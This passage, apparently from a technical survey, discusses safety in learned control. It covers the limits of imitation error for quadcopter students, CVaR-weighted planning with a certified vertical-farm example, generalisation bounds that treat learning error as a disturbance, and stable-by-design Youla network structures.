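The theorem covers pushes but not banned regions. A plausible reason for the result with the cubes is that a small change in the target can switch the best route from the left of a cube to the right, so the correct action changes abruptly. A student trained on only 30 targets cannot learn exactly where the switch occurs.

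Slutzky and colleagues report no collision rates, so their results do not show how often any student enters a banned cube. They compare student and teacher only in states from the teacher's own flights, so the student never has to deal with the consequences of its own errors. The error on recorded drives has the same limitation, and it often failed to predict how well a car drove.

A student with a smaller imitation error could even be more dangerous. Suppose one student copies its teacher perfectly except in the 10 steps out of 100 that take it round a cube, where its actions are wrong by 20%. Its error on the scale above is 40, but it may hit the cube. Another student, whose actions are wrong by 12% at every step, has an error of 144 but may pass the cube at a safe distance. Flying both students and counting their collisions would test their safety directly.

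Slutzky and colleagues used imitation error because safety requirements change the reward a policy can earn, which makes rewards hard to compare between teachers. They conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, and suggest looking for ways to describe tasks that make the safe action change more smoothly. The quadcopter experiment does not test the first claim, because it did not vary the number of training targets. The Lipschitz argument implies that denser training targets would help, though the number needed could grow quickly.

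### Weighing the average against the worst cases

H∞ control considers only the worst disturbance, which may be extremely unlikely. A less extreme measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. An engineer can then give each policy the score

(1 − ω) × average cost + ω × CVaR

and choose the weight ω between 0 and 1. Suppose a fast policy costs 1 in 95 runs out of 100 and 21 in the other five. Its average cost is 2.0 and its CVaR at 5% is 21. A slower policy costs 2.5 in 95 runs and 6.5 in the other five, so its average is 2.7 and its CVaR is 6.5. The fast policy has the better score only if ω is below about 0.05.

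Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems*, use a score of this kind, but apply the CVaR to how badly a plan misses a safety requirement instead of to its cost. They prove that raising ω never lowers the average cost of the best plan and never raises its CVaR. To see why, divide the score by 1 − ω, so that it becomes average cost + λ × CVaR, with λ = ω/(1 − ω). Let plan 1 be best for a small weight λ₁ and plan 2 for a larger weight λ₂. Each plan scores at least as well as the other under its own weight. Adding these two inequalities gives

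(λ₂ − λ₁) × (CVaR of plan 2 − CVaR of plan 1) ≤ 0

so plan 2 cannot have the higher CVaR. It then cannot have the lower average cost either, or it would have beaten plan 1 under λ₁. The proof requires the best possible plan for each weight, which neural-network training does not guarantee.

Estimating the worst cases also takes more data than estimating the average. With 400 scenarios, only 20 determine the CVaR at 5%, so a plan can easily overfit to them. Lefringhausen and colleagues therefore check every plan on 5,000 new scenarios. If they cannot certify that the plan misses the requirement in at most 5% of cases, they raise ω and plan again, up to eight attempts.

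The method was tested on a simulated vertical farm that had to produce a minimum yield of tomatoes. After 75 days of noisy measurements, it planned the temperature, water, light and carbon dioxide for the last 25 days. It certified a plan in 155 of 200 runs, and none of those plans missed the target. A planner that ignored the remaining uncertainty missed the target in 119 of 191 runs.

The median cost of the certified plans was 24% above that of a planner with perfect knowledge of the crop and all future disturbances. This figure is an upper estimate of the increase due to caution, because part of it comes from uncertainty about the future, which any real planner faces. The method plans a fixed sequence of inputs instead of training a neural-network policy.

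### Learning error as a disturbance

The errors of a learned policy can themselves act like pushes. Fabiani writes the learned policy's action as the correct action plus an error that depends on the observation. For a linear system this gives

next state = A × state + B × correct action + B × learning error

Unlike wind, this disturbance depends on where the machine goes, so the error has to be small in every state the closed loop can reach.

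To bound the generalisation gap, Fabiani compares two policies whose training data differ in a single example. Let ζ be the largest difference between their actions for the same observation. If the closed loop multiplies any existing difference between the two runs by a factor ρ at each step, the runs can differ by at most

ζ + ρζ + ρ²ζ + … = ζ/(1 − ρ)

This limit is 2ζ for ρ = 0.5 and 10ζ for ρ = 0.9. If a learned network added a correction to the steering of the car in the lane, ρ would be 1 − K, and the limit would be 1.3ζ for a gain of 0.75 and 2ζ for a gain of 0.5. The lower gain, which works better in rain, would therefore amplify learning errors more.

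Fabiani's simulated example uses kernel regression, which predicts an action from the similarity between the current state and each training example. As the number of examples grew from 25 to 1,000, ζ shrank roughly in inverse proportion, and so did the difference between the two runs after 40 steps.

A neural network need not behave like this, because it can memorise the gust in every training run. If it does, replacing one run changes its action at that run's starting point by the full difference between the old and new gusts, however many other runs there are. Good damping limits the effect of such a change but does not stop the network from memorising.

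### Networks that are stable by design

Some engineers avoid part of the trade-off by choosing a network structure that cannot make the system unstable. Take a system with next state = 2x + u + push, which is unstable without control. A simple controller, u = −1.5x, turns this into 0.5x + push, which is stable. If a neural network then adds its own action based on x, it can make the system unstable again. Adding x, for example, gives 1.5x + push.

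The network can instead receive only the difference between the actual state and the state a model predicted. If the model is exact, this difference is the latest push. The prediction already includes the network's own action, so the network cannot affect its own input or create a runaway loop. If pushes never exceed 1 and the network's action never exceeds ten times the push, the state stays below (1 + 10)/(1 − 0.5) = 22.

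This structure is called a Youla parameterisation. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) combines it with a recurrent equilibrium network, whose outputs stay bounded for bounded inputs whatever its weights. The policy therefore remains stable throughout training with ordinary gradient methods. In principle, the restriction rules out little, since every linear controller that stabilises a linear system can be written in this form.

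But stability is a weak form of robustness. In the example, the simple controller alone would keep the state below 2, so a badly trained network could make the deviations 11 times as large without breaking the stability guarantee. The car in the lane is stable for every gain between 0 and 2, but the engineer still has to choose between a gain suited to clear weather and one suited to rain. The controllers of Boroujeni and colleagues were also stable by design, but some of their robots still collided.

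The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If the real system multiplies the state by 2.2 instead of 2, the prediction error includes 0.2x as well as the push. The network's earlier actions affect x, so they now affect the network's input too. A network that reacts strongly enough to this input can make the system unstable.
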